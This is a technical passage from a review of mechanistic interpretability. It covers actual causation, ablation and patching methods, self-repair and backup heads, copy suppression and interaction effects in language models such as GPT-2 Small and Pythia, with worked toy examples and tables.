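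The modified definition still leaves some arbitrary choices. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Under the modified definition, Jane is part of the cause if the least Julie could have given was half a lethal dose, but not if Julie could have given none. In a network, the corresponding options are the replacement values that the researcher allows. Whether one component counts as part of the cause can therefore depend on whether ablation sets another component to zero or only to its average.

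Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model contains. Halpern and Pearl describe an engineer who switches a train onto the right-hand of two tracks that later rejoin. Flipping the switch does not cause the train to arrive if the model has one variable for the track taken, but it does if each track has its own variable, unless the modeller rules out the possibility that a track fails on its own. Someone who divides a transformer into neurons may likewise get different causes from someone who divides it into heads. Andreas and Guenther (2022) see a deeper problem with counterfactual accounts, arguing that the strategy these accounts use to solve overdetermination and preemption is also what gives wrong results for switches.

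### What one-at-a-time ablation misses

Mueller brought these puzzles into interpretability. He argues that searches over single components systematically miss redundant causes. In his example, two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum activation. When both are active, ablating either one has little effect because the other keeps the later neuron near that maximum, so the search discards both. He also rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the misses towards those kinds.

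It is less clear how often overdetermination occurs in trained networks. Mueller notes that researchers can prune or distil these networks with little loss, which suggests plenty of redundancy, but he acknowledges that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each remains detectable.

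He treats preemption as the better-documented case, citing backup heads. He claims that ordinary ablation finds the active component A₁ but misses the backup A₂ unless the researcher has already ablated A₁. But in the table above, ablating A₁ raises A₂ from 0 to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, so ordinary ablation misses both components.

Mueller's claim holds only if the backup is incomplete or the researcher measures direct effects. If A₂ = r × ReLU(x − A₁), where r is the share of A₁'s lost contribution that the backup restores, then ablating A₁ lowers B by 1 − r. With r = 0.7, roughly the figure that Heimersheim and Nanda take from measurements of self-repair, B drops by 0.3, which is usually detectable. As r approaches 1, the drop falls below whatever threshold the researcher uses, and Mueller remarks that such thresholds tend to be arbitrary. Measuring direct effects reveals A₁ from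 the start, whatever the value of r, which makes the instruction to ablate A₁ first easy to follow. If the backup is complete and the researcher measures only total effects, single ablations don't show which component to ablate first.

### Dependence that does not carry over

Mueller also warns that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

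The suppressor network behaves in the same way if a single earlier component A drives both the interference and the suppressor, so that I = A and S = A:

| Run | A | I | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A component S can depend on another component A to activate it, and the output B can depend on S, even though ablating A leaves B unchanged. In that case, a search that keeps only components whose ablation affects the output will find S but miss A.

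This creates a dilemma for Lewis, who dealt with preemption by counting c as a cause of e whenever a chain of dependences links them. If one assassin shoots a dictator and a second holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger, the death does not depend on her decision to take aim. But it does depend on her bullet once the bullet is in flight, and the bullet depends on her taking aim, so the chain makes her a cause. The same rule makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. Halpern and Pearl handle preemption without chains, and on their definition causation is not transitive.

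Transitivity holds if B lies on every path from A to C and A can bring about every value of B. Mueller doubts that single neurons or heads often form such bottlenecks. The whole residual stream is such a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much.

Mueller also shows that scoring components only by their effect on the final output can miss dependencies between them. An earlier study had found a circuit that Pythia 70M, a very small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit was made up of features, the simpler parts into which an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder breaks up activations. It included a "next in the sequence" feature in an attention layer, but no features feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target. He found features for particular numbers in the first layer, for runs of numbers in the second, and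 for increasing runs in the third. The search also returned features that respond to bracketed citation numbers, which may reflect little more than the texts he used. Following every local dependence in this way would soon produce a circuit too large to read.

### Three gates and two directions of patching

Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits have already shown that noising and denoising can disagree. Chen and colleagues build on this by treating circuits as combinations of three gates. The overdetermination network is an OR gate, the joint-cause network is an AND gate, and the third gate, which they call an ADDER, outputs the sum of its inputs. The table below follows their toy version, in which the ADDER's inputs are 1 and 1.5, and adds the preemption network, which they do not consider. In the corrupted run, x and every activation that depends on it are 0, except for any activation the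 experimenter patches.

| Network | B, clean run | Noise A₁ | Noise A₂ | B, corrupted run | Denoise A₁ | Denoise A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Preemption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As in those toy circuits, noising finds the inputs of the AND gate and denoising finds those of the OR gate. Either method finds the inputs of the ADDER.

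In the preemption network, denoising finds the active component, but neither denoising nor noising finds the backup, A₂. A₂ outputs 0 on both the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching it replaces 0 with 0. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as one side of an OR gate. That works for the normally active head, but a fully silent backup does not behave like an OR-gate input under either kind of patching.

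### Combining noising and denoising

Most automated searches for circuits use noising alone, and Chen and colleagues work out how each handles an OR gate. ACDC, a greedy method, tests the connections between components one at a time and permanently deletes any whose corruption barely changes the output. It deletes the first OR-gate input it tests and keeps the second, which is now necessary, so the search order determines which input survives. EdgePruning, which learns an on-off weight for every connection, also tends to keep one input, depending on the starting weights. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact, so it misses both inputs.

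A circuit can pass the usual test of faithfulness even if it omits some inputs of an OR gate, because one input is enough to keep the gate working. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. Such a circuit must contain every input of each OR gate but needs only one input of each AND gate. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour can therefore differ from the smallest whose removal destroys it, and both can leave out working parts.

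They remedy this by running each search in both directions. They label connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. They tried this on GPT-2 Small with three tasks: indirect object identification; completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year; and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject, such as "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". For circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size. The gap was widest for edge attribution patching, as expected from the analysis.

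The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. For indirect object identification circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs of combined circuits differed on fewer connections than pairs found with noising alone, on average about 22 fewer for ACDC, 5 fewer for edge attribution patching and 90 fewer for EdgePruning.

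The best evidence that the gates are meaningful comes from comparing them with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads years earlier. Inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, as when several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. Inputs to an AND gate mostly came from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The labelling procedure did not use these roles, so it did not guarantee the match. Removing a single OR connection also had little effect, but this is weaker evidence because the method had used nearly the same criterion to label the connection OR.

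The combined circuits were about as faithful as noising-only ones, except with edge attribution patching, where they were clearly more faithful. Chen and colleagues concede that this overall similarity makes it hard to show that combined circuits are better. The labels also depend on where each search stops. ADDER connections end up in the AND group if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, and in the OR group if it is much smaller. The researchers assume that the two circuits line up best when they have equal numbers of connections, and support this with a misalignment score they designed. Even then, ACDC found the three kinds of connection in nearly equal numbers, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections. The number of OR gates counted in GPT-2 Small therefore depends on the method.

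As the preemption row of the table shows, an active component with a complete backup responds to denoising but not to noising, so the method would label it OR even though no other component is doing the same work at the time. Finding OR connections in GPT-2 Small therefore does not settle whether language models contain simultaneous overdetermination. Chen and colleagues say that any circuit is a combination of their three gates, but in all three a stronger input never weakens the output. Such gates cannot represent a backup that stays inactive because another component is active, since that requires an inhibitory connection.

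### Whether "the cause" is the right target

Most of the philosophical work aims to decide what caused a particular event, often in order to assign responsibility for it. Halpern and Pearl distinguish this backward-looking question from the forward-looking question of whether changing one variable could change another. They note that many of the subtleties disappear when the question is about variables in general. In all three small networks, A₁ can affect B under some setting of A₂.

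The definitions of actual causation also take the equations as given and use them to determine what counts as a cause. A researcher studying a mechanism is instead trying to find a short, readable equation. Someone who knows that B = 1 − ReLU(1 − A₁ − A₂) can predict the result of every ablation and patch, and deciding whether A₁ is "a cause" or "part of a cause" adds no further prediction. Lewis thought symmetric overdetermination was a poor test for theories of causation because people have no clear judgements about it, but describing a network doesn't require such judgements.

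A list of causes can leave out a lot, as one of Halpern's examples shows. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies' shares are necessary. If it takes 80, only A's share is enough by itself. If it takes 50, either share is enough. The amounts dumped are the same in all three cases. Similarly, two heads might write the same vectors into the residual stream while the threshold of a later component determines whether they form an AND gate or an OR gate, so a description of the mechanism has to include that threshold.

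Actual causation matters when someone wants to know why a model gave a particular answer. An inactive backup component played no part in producing that answer, so listing it among the causes would be wrong. But if the aim is to disable the behaviour, the backup matters as much as the active component, because ablating either one alone leaves the output intact.

A full description would need something like the table of ablations at the start of this section, plus the activations in each row. That takes four runs per prompt for two components and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the indirect object identification circuit, even with only one replacement value per head. Mueller accepts that trying every combination is impractical and suggests greedy searches over sets of components as a compromise.

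## Experiments that remove one component and watch the others respond

Testing every combination of components is impractical, but researchers can learn a good deal by ablating one component, or a small group of similar ones, and recording how the contributions of the others change. Since 2022, they have repeatedly found that later components change in ways that partly offset the ablation, an effect called self-repair. They disagree about how to interpret this change. Later components may take over the ablated component's function, or they may already have been counteracting that component and have less to counteract once it is removed.

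### The name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching in the ablated model to find which heads now acted directly on the logits. Heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer now contributed the most. Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the right answer less than before, and the other, 10.7, now raised it.

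The researchers picked eight of the heads that now supported the answer, all with an effect above 2% and none belonging to another group. They admit that the choice was arbitrary. The name "backup name mover" fits some of the eight better than others. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to "Mary" and copy it, much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favors "John", the wrong answer, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

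Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have responded to the ablation. The heads in a layer all read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so removing 9.6 and 9.9 cannot change the output of 9.0 and 9.7. The removal can only change how later parts of the model use what those two heads write.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random activations at each step, so that the model learns to work with parts missing.

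### Whole layers of a larger model

McGrath and colleagues could test that guess because their 7-billion-parameter model, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct next word is "baseball". They resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token, using 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer.

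When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 began to contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. In the intact model, many of the late MLP layers lowered the score of the top answer, an effect the researchers call erasure. These layers lowered the score less after the ablation removed an attention layer that promoted that answer.

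A toy model illustrates erasure and self-repair. A component x copies an input u, and the output is y = x + f. Under erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is ablated. Under self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u when ablation sets x to 0, so y stays at u. In both cases x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero. The total effect therefore does not distinguish erasure from self-repair, although without ablation the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs u.

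Across all prompts, the researchers compared the direct effect of each ablated layer with the summed changes in the direct effects of later layers. The two were closely related only at intermediate depths, because early layers have almost no direct effect and the last layers have few layers after them to respond. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. When a middle layer was ablated, the changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

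These figures combine the Hydra effect with reduced erasure, in proportions that change with depth. At layer 23, nearly the whole response came from MLP layers that erased less. The best-known measurements of self-repair therefore largely measure reduced erasure.

McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They concluded that this disproved the dropout hypothesis, but it leaves open whether dropout strengthened self-repair in GPT-2.

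### A head that lowers the leading answer

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the negative name mover 10.7 does in ordinary text. When earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text.

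This explains why the head suppressed "Mary" less when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. The stream contained less that favoured "Mary", so there was less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. They calculated each head's share of the self-repair by dividing its change by the sum of the changes over all later heads. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%.

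Judging by the weights that connect the heads, a negative head attends more to a name that the name movers are copying, while a backup head attends less to it. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. The researchers also removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary". Most backup heads hardly responded, so some other part of that output, which nobody has identified, must normally reduce their copying.

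### Single heads on ordinary text

These experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from its own training data and resample-ablated each head with unrelated text. They defined self-repair as

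self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models from other families. On average, self-repair was rarely complete, and it varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the loss after ablation had no clear relation to the direct effect.

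Part of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S, proportional to the stream's length, just before the logits are computed. Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of the repair.

Suppose the stream contains 10.2 units in favour of the right token and S is 1.02, so that the logit is 10. A head supplies 0.51 of those units, which gives it a direct effect of 0.51 ÷ 1.02 = 0.5. Ablating it leaves 9.69 units, and with S unchanged the logit would fall to 9.5. But the head's output pointed roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it also shortens the stream. If S drops to 1.00, the logit is 9.69, and the model has lost 0.31 instead of 0.5. In general,

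change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S′ is the value after ablation. Here that is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Normalisation has "repaired" 38% of the head's effect, although no other component has changed its output.

The size of this effect depends on the measure, because the same division also enlarges the logits of rival tokens. Suppose a wrong answer has a logit of 7 and the head does not affect it. The logit difference is 3 before the ablation. After the ablation, it is 2.5 if S is held fixed and 9.69 − 7.14 = 2.55 if S can change, so normalisation restores only 10% of the loss by this measure. Rushing and Nanda scored only the right token's logit, after centring all the logits on zero, so normalisation probably counts for more in their results than it would with the logit difference used on IOI.

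They confirmed the shrinkage for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S fell on about 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been increasing it. Only the normalisation could have responded, because the MLP block in Pythia models runs in parallel with the heads of its layer and does not take their output as input.

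Across models, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough estimate because they had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. They also describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Another part of the effect came from individual neurons in the last MLP layer. Most of the neurons that compensated strongly had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the ablation, as in the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole layers. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 restored at least a tenth of the head's effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined, but which neuron did so depended on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more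 than 16% of tokens. The top neurons look more important than they are, because the researchers picked them from thousands of candidates after the ablation, and many smaller changes in both directions cancel out.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Every replacement value as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the usual ablation experiment hides how a later component's response varies with the signal, because it tests only one replacement value. One value cannot show whether the component switched on when the signal disappeared or had been responding in proportion to the signal all along, so they varied the value gradually.

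They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single attribute. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two prompts, and Δ the partner's activation minus the clean one. Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The clean activation corresponds to a dose of +1, the partner's to −1, and their midpoint, which carries no information about which of the two prompts the model received, to 0. Suppose the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 2 on its partner. Then m = 3 and Δ = 2 − 4 = −2, and zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × (3 − 0)/(−2) = −3. Zero ablation therefore reverses the signal and triples its strength instead of removing it.

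On the other prompt of the pair, zero ablation does the opposite. There the clean activation is 2 and the partner's is 4, so Δ is +2 and the dose is +3. The table gives the doses for both prompts:

| Replacement | Dose where the activation is 4 | Dose where the activation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −3 | +3 |
| A dataset average of 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

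Zero ablation removes the difference between the prompts by giving the neuron the same value on both, but this value is far outside the range the neuron occupies on either. The problem is worse when the contrast is small. For example, with activations of 3.1 and 2.9, zero ablation gives doses of −30 and +30.

Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the dataset is balanced, but individual pairs can still receive large doses, up to 5.1 in these experiments. In resample ablation, a replacement from a statement with the same verdict leaves the dose near +1, so it ablates almost nothing, while one from a statement with the opposite verdict gives a dose near −1. These two outcomes are about equally likely when the set of true and false statements is balanced, which may partly explain why McGrath and colleagues needed so many replacements.

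Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a change of variable and not in itself a finding. Their empirical claim is about how later parts of the model respond to the dose.

### The straight-line law

In each model, a "core" of one or two neurons strongly affected the verdict. Swapping in the partner's activations cut the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%. These figures somewhat overstate the core's importance, because the swap reverses the signal instead of removing it. If the effect is linear, removing the signal would reduce the preference by about half as much.

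They then studied later "directions", meaning the fixed vectors that single neurons or slices of attention heads add to the stream. They chose these from the weights alone, before any intervention, by looking for vectors that raise or lower the scores of words connected with truth and falsity. To measure what a direction r contributes at a given dose, they held the core at that dose and replaced r's activation with the one it has on the partner prompt, where the core received the mirror-image dose. The contribution E is the resulting drop in the preference for the right verdict. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that

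E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the core and γ is a fixed slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

In one Qwen2.5-7B neuron, "own" is about −1.79 and γ about −1.16. The fitted contribution is −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core at the midpoint and −0.63 after a full swap. The neuron works against the right verdict at every dose in this range, but less so as the core weakens. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would see its contribution rise by more than a logit and might well mistake it for a backup.

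Of the 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, with 52 opposing and 16 reinforcing. This ratio may not be representative of whole models, because the directions were a selected group. The same response appeared in the models before instruction tuning, so fine-tuning did not create it.

The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This counts against a sharp switch between the fitted doses, but it does not show that the relation is exactly linear. Measured by squared error, joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new points about four times better than the fitted lines, and a slightly curved line did about six times better.

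Beyond −1 the responses level off and the law no longer holds. This limits what the law can explain about earlier studies, because zero ablation often falls beyond that point, as in the worked case above. The law also needs a paired prompt. A random passage of ordinary text has no obvious partner, so the law does not yet cover Rushing and Nanda's data.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked for it. Several contributions also changed from negative to positive at large enough doses, which rescaling cannot cause. The small share is compatible with the much larger one that Rushing and Nanda found, because swapping in a partner's activation need not reduce the norm of the residual stream as a deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not extend to deletions.

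### Back to the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues returned to GPT-2 Small and indirect object identification to test the law on a task they had not designed. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and made 300 pairs of prompts by exchanging the two names. Of the ten heads that earlier researchers had described in later layers, where the intervention can affect them, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes.

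Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had by far the steepest response, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response. It became nearly straight when the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the core, which suggests that much of the core's influence on 11.10 passes through 10.7.

Of the four backup heads that Wang and colleagues thought most like name movers, 9.0 cannot respond to the layer 9 name movers, 10.1 and 10.6 barely respond, and 10.10 has a slope of only −0.02. The two experiments differ, though, because Wang and colleagues also removed 10.0 and used a different kind of replacement. The count of seven also depends on the reference values. When Ahmad and colleagues used those from their true-or-false experiments, all ten heads had slopes that differed reliably from zero.

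### Opposition or backup

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that nothing is recruited when a component disappears. Later parts were already opposing it, and the ablation ends the opposition. Suppose, to see what depends on this, that an ablated component contributes 1.0 to the right answer and that a later component makes up 0.7 of the loss:

| | Opposition | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Later component, intact model | −0.7 | 0 |
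| Later component, after ablation | 0 | +0.7 |
| Output, intact model | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Output, after ablation | 0 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both columns show the same loss and the same change in the later component. Under opposition, the loss of 0.3 correctly measures the component's net contribution, which its direct effect of 1.0 overstates. Under backup, the component was supplying the whole output, and the loss understates its role. Ablating that one component therefore disables the behaviour under opposition but not under backup.

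Ablating only the later component in the intact model distinguishes these two cases. The output rises from 0.3 to 1.0 under opposition and does not change under backup. Wang and colleagues found that patching head 10.7 raised the logit difference, so it behaves like an opponent on this test.

The straight-line law separates backups from counterweights less well. The small preemption network described earlier, with its backup A₂ = ReLU(x − A₁), fits the law exactly. On a pair of prompts with x = 1 and x = 0, a dose of λ sets A₁ to (1 + λ)/2 on the first prompt. A₂ is then (1 − λ)/2 on that prompt and 0 on its partner for every dose. Its contribution is therefore 0.5 − 0.5λ, a straight line with a negative slope, so it would count as a counterweight under Ahmad and colleagues' definition. But A₂ opposes nothing in the intact network, because its contribution there is 0.

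A direction with a negative slope opposed the answer before the ablation only if its intact contribution, own + γ, was also negative. That contribution is strongly negative for the Qwen neuron, and the opposition reading fits that neuron well. But by the fitted lines, roughly a fifth of the 52 counterweights supported the right verdict in the intact model. One direction in Mistral-7B contributed about 0.22 when the model was intact and 0.30 with the core at the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues would describe this as steady support of 0.30 minus opposition of 0.08 to the core, but the direction could equally be a part that helps, and helps more when another part fails. Name mover 10.0, which copies the right answer in the intact model, also has a negative slope.

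Ahmad and colleagues found that the weights alone predict fairly well which directions respond most strongly to the core, though not whether they oppose or reinforce it. This finding does not distinguish backups from opponents either, because a trained network's weights stay fixed during an ablation and so determine both kinds of response in advance.

The evidence for the law comes from only two tasks, IOI and a true-or-false task, and from directions chosen for their vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that it does not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and become active only under ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have re-analysed the backup heads differently, through the interactions between components.

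### Why training would produce either pattern

A language model's heads are not ablated in ordinary use, so an ability to compensate for ablation looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can work without it. No experiment has tested this.

Opposition is easier to explain because it can be useful in an intact model. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily and gives little extra reward for raising the right token's probability when it is already high. A head that lowers the probability of the leading answer can therefore improve the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small was somewhat overconfident and became underconfident when they removed the direct effect of head 10.7. They also suggest that such heads may correct early layers that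 copy words too readily. They did not follow the head's development during training to test either explanation. They found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda favour a hypothesis called iterative inference, which could explain both patterns. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects whatever error remains. If several heads can move a name, the first to do so may also write a signal that stops later heads from moving it again. Ablating the first head removes that signal, so a later head moves the name instead.

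When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one GPT-2 Medium head to its own input, the head contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. The backup name movers also move names in other kinds of text, which suggests that they are ordinary name movers later in the model rather than a dedicated reserve. When given the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to copy names on IOI as well. However, previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to be repaired in this way. Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal and suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or too resource-intensive, for several layers to share.

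## Experiments that remove several components together

Ablating components one at a time predicts the effect of removing several together only if the individual effects are additive, and in GPT-2 Small they often aren't. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroed heads on IOI prompts where the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. Removing the three name movers together lowered it by 0.28, and removing the eight backup name movers lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven single-head effects (0.67).

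The size of the discrepancy depends on the behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all*, a 2026 study of sycophancy, ablated ten heads together and separately. The joint effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects for one kind of sycophancy, but 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two other kinds.

GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³, far too many to test. Testing all 10,296 pairs is manageable in a model this small, but testing pairs misses any effect that appears only when three or more heads are removed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure interactions with far fewer runs.

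### Interaction from four runs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow their method from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt and the intermediate variable is one component. They compare the output Y in four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, the clean run with the component noised, and the corrupted run with the component denoised. From these they define

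NIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised),

PIE = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted),

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted).

NIE is the natural indirect effect, called "indirect" because the prompt influences the answer through the component. PIE is the pure indirect effect, and INT is the interaction, the amount by which the component's effect grows when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. Noising measures PIE + INT, while denoising measures only PIE.

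The word "pure" can be misleading, because PIE also depends on the rest of the model, which in this case is processing the corrupted prompt. The names also vary between authors. Judea Pearl introduced what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE in 2001, under the name "natural indirect effect".

The table shows how the definitions apply to one input of an OR gate, one input of an AND gate, and the silent backup from the preemption network.

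| Component | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silent backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

INT thus separates OR from AND, but it gives a completely silent backup the same score as a component with no function at all.

For components ablated together, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction, xINT. For a pair,

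loss from ablating A and B = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

and larger sets have a further term for every triple, every group of four, and so on. In the OR gate, ablating both inputs costs 1 while ablating either alone costs nothing, so xINT is +1. In the AND gate, ablating both costs 1 and ablating either alone also costs 1, so xINT is 1 − 2 = −1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT. INT measures how A's effect changes when the rest of the model goes from corrupted to clean, whereas xINT measures how it changes when B goes from intact to ablated. A reader who sees "negative interaction" in a paper needs to check which of the two it means.

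### When interactions are large

If INT were always small, noising and denoising would rank the heads in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only changes a word from singular to plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 with swapped names but 0.509 with three unrelated names. It was 0.513 for a task where the model must predict a year later than a given one. The correlation was lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

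They also proved that INT can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that reaches the later layers by other routes, and how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. A computation without curvature adds the effects of its inputs, so it has no interaction. As the two prompts become more similar, both distances shrink, and their product shrinks faster than the component's own effect.

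Similar prompts can produce a small interaction because they fail to engage the mechanism. With swapped names, ranking heads by NIE would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, whereas with unrelated names, induction head 5.5 ranks second of 144. Nearly all of this head's effect is interaction, so it ranks low when the prompts suppress the interaction.

The same result explains why the problem is mostly absent from compiled models, whose weights researchers generate from a written program. The compiler stores each of the program's variables in its own direction of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable can interact with the rest only if some operation combines it with another variable that also differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found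 an INT below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. A method for finding circuits can therefore do well on such models without accounting for interactions.

### The IOI circuit again

In GPT-2 Small, the sign of INT mostly follows the roles that Wang and colleagues gave the heads. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt:

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
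|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 9.6 is the hardest case for single ablations. It copies the correct name, and denoising it raises the logit difference by more than 1. But noising it in an otherwise clean run improves the model's performance, so it ranks 142nd of 144 heads by NIE. A search that kept only the components whose removal does the most damage would discard this head, even though it is one of the three name movers.

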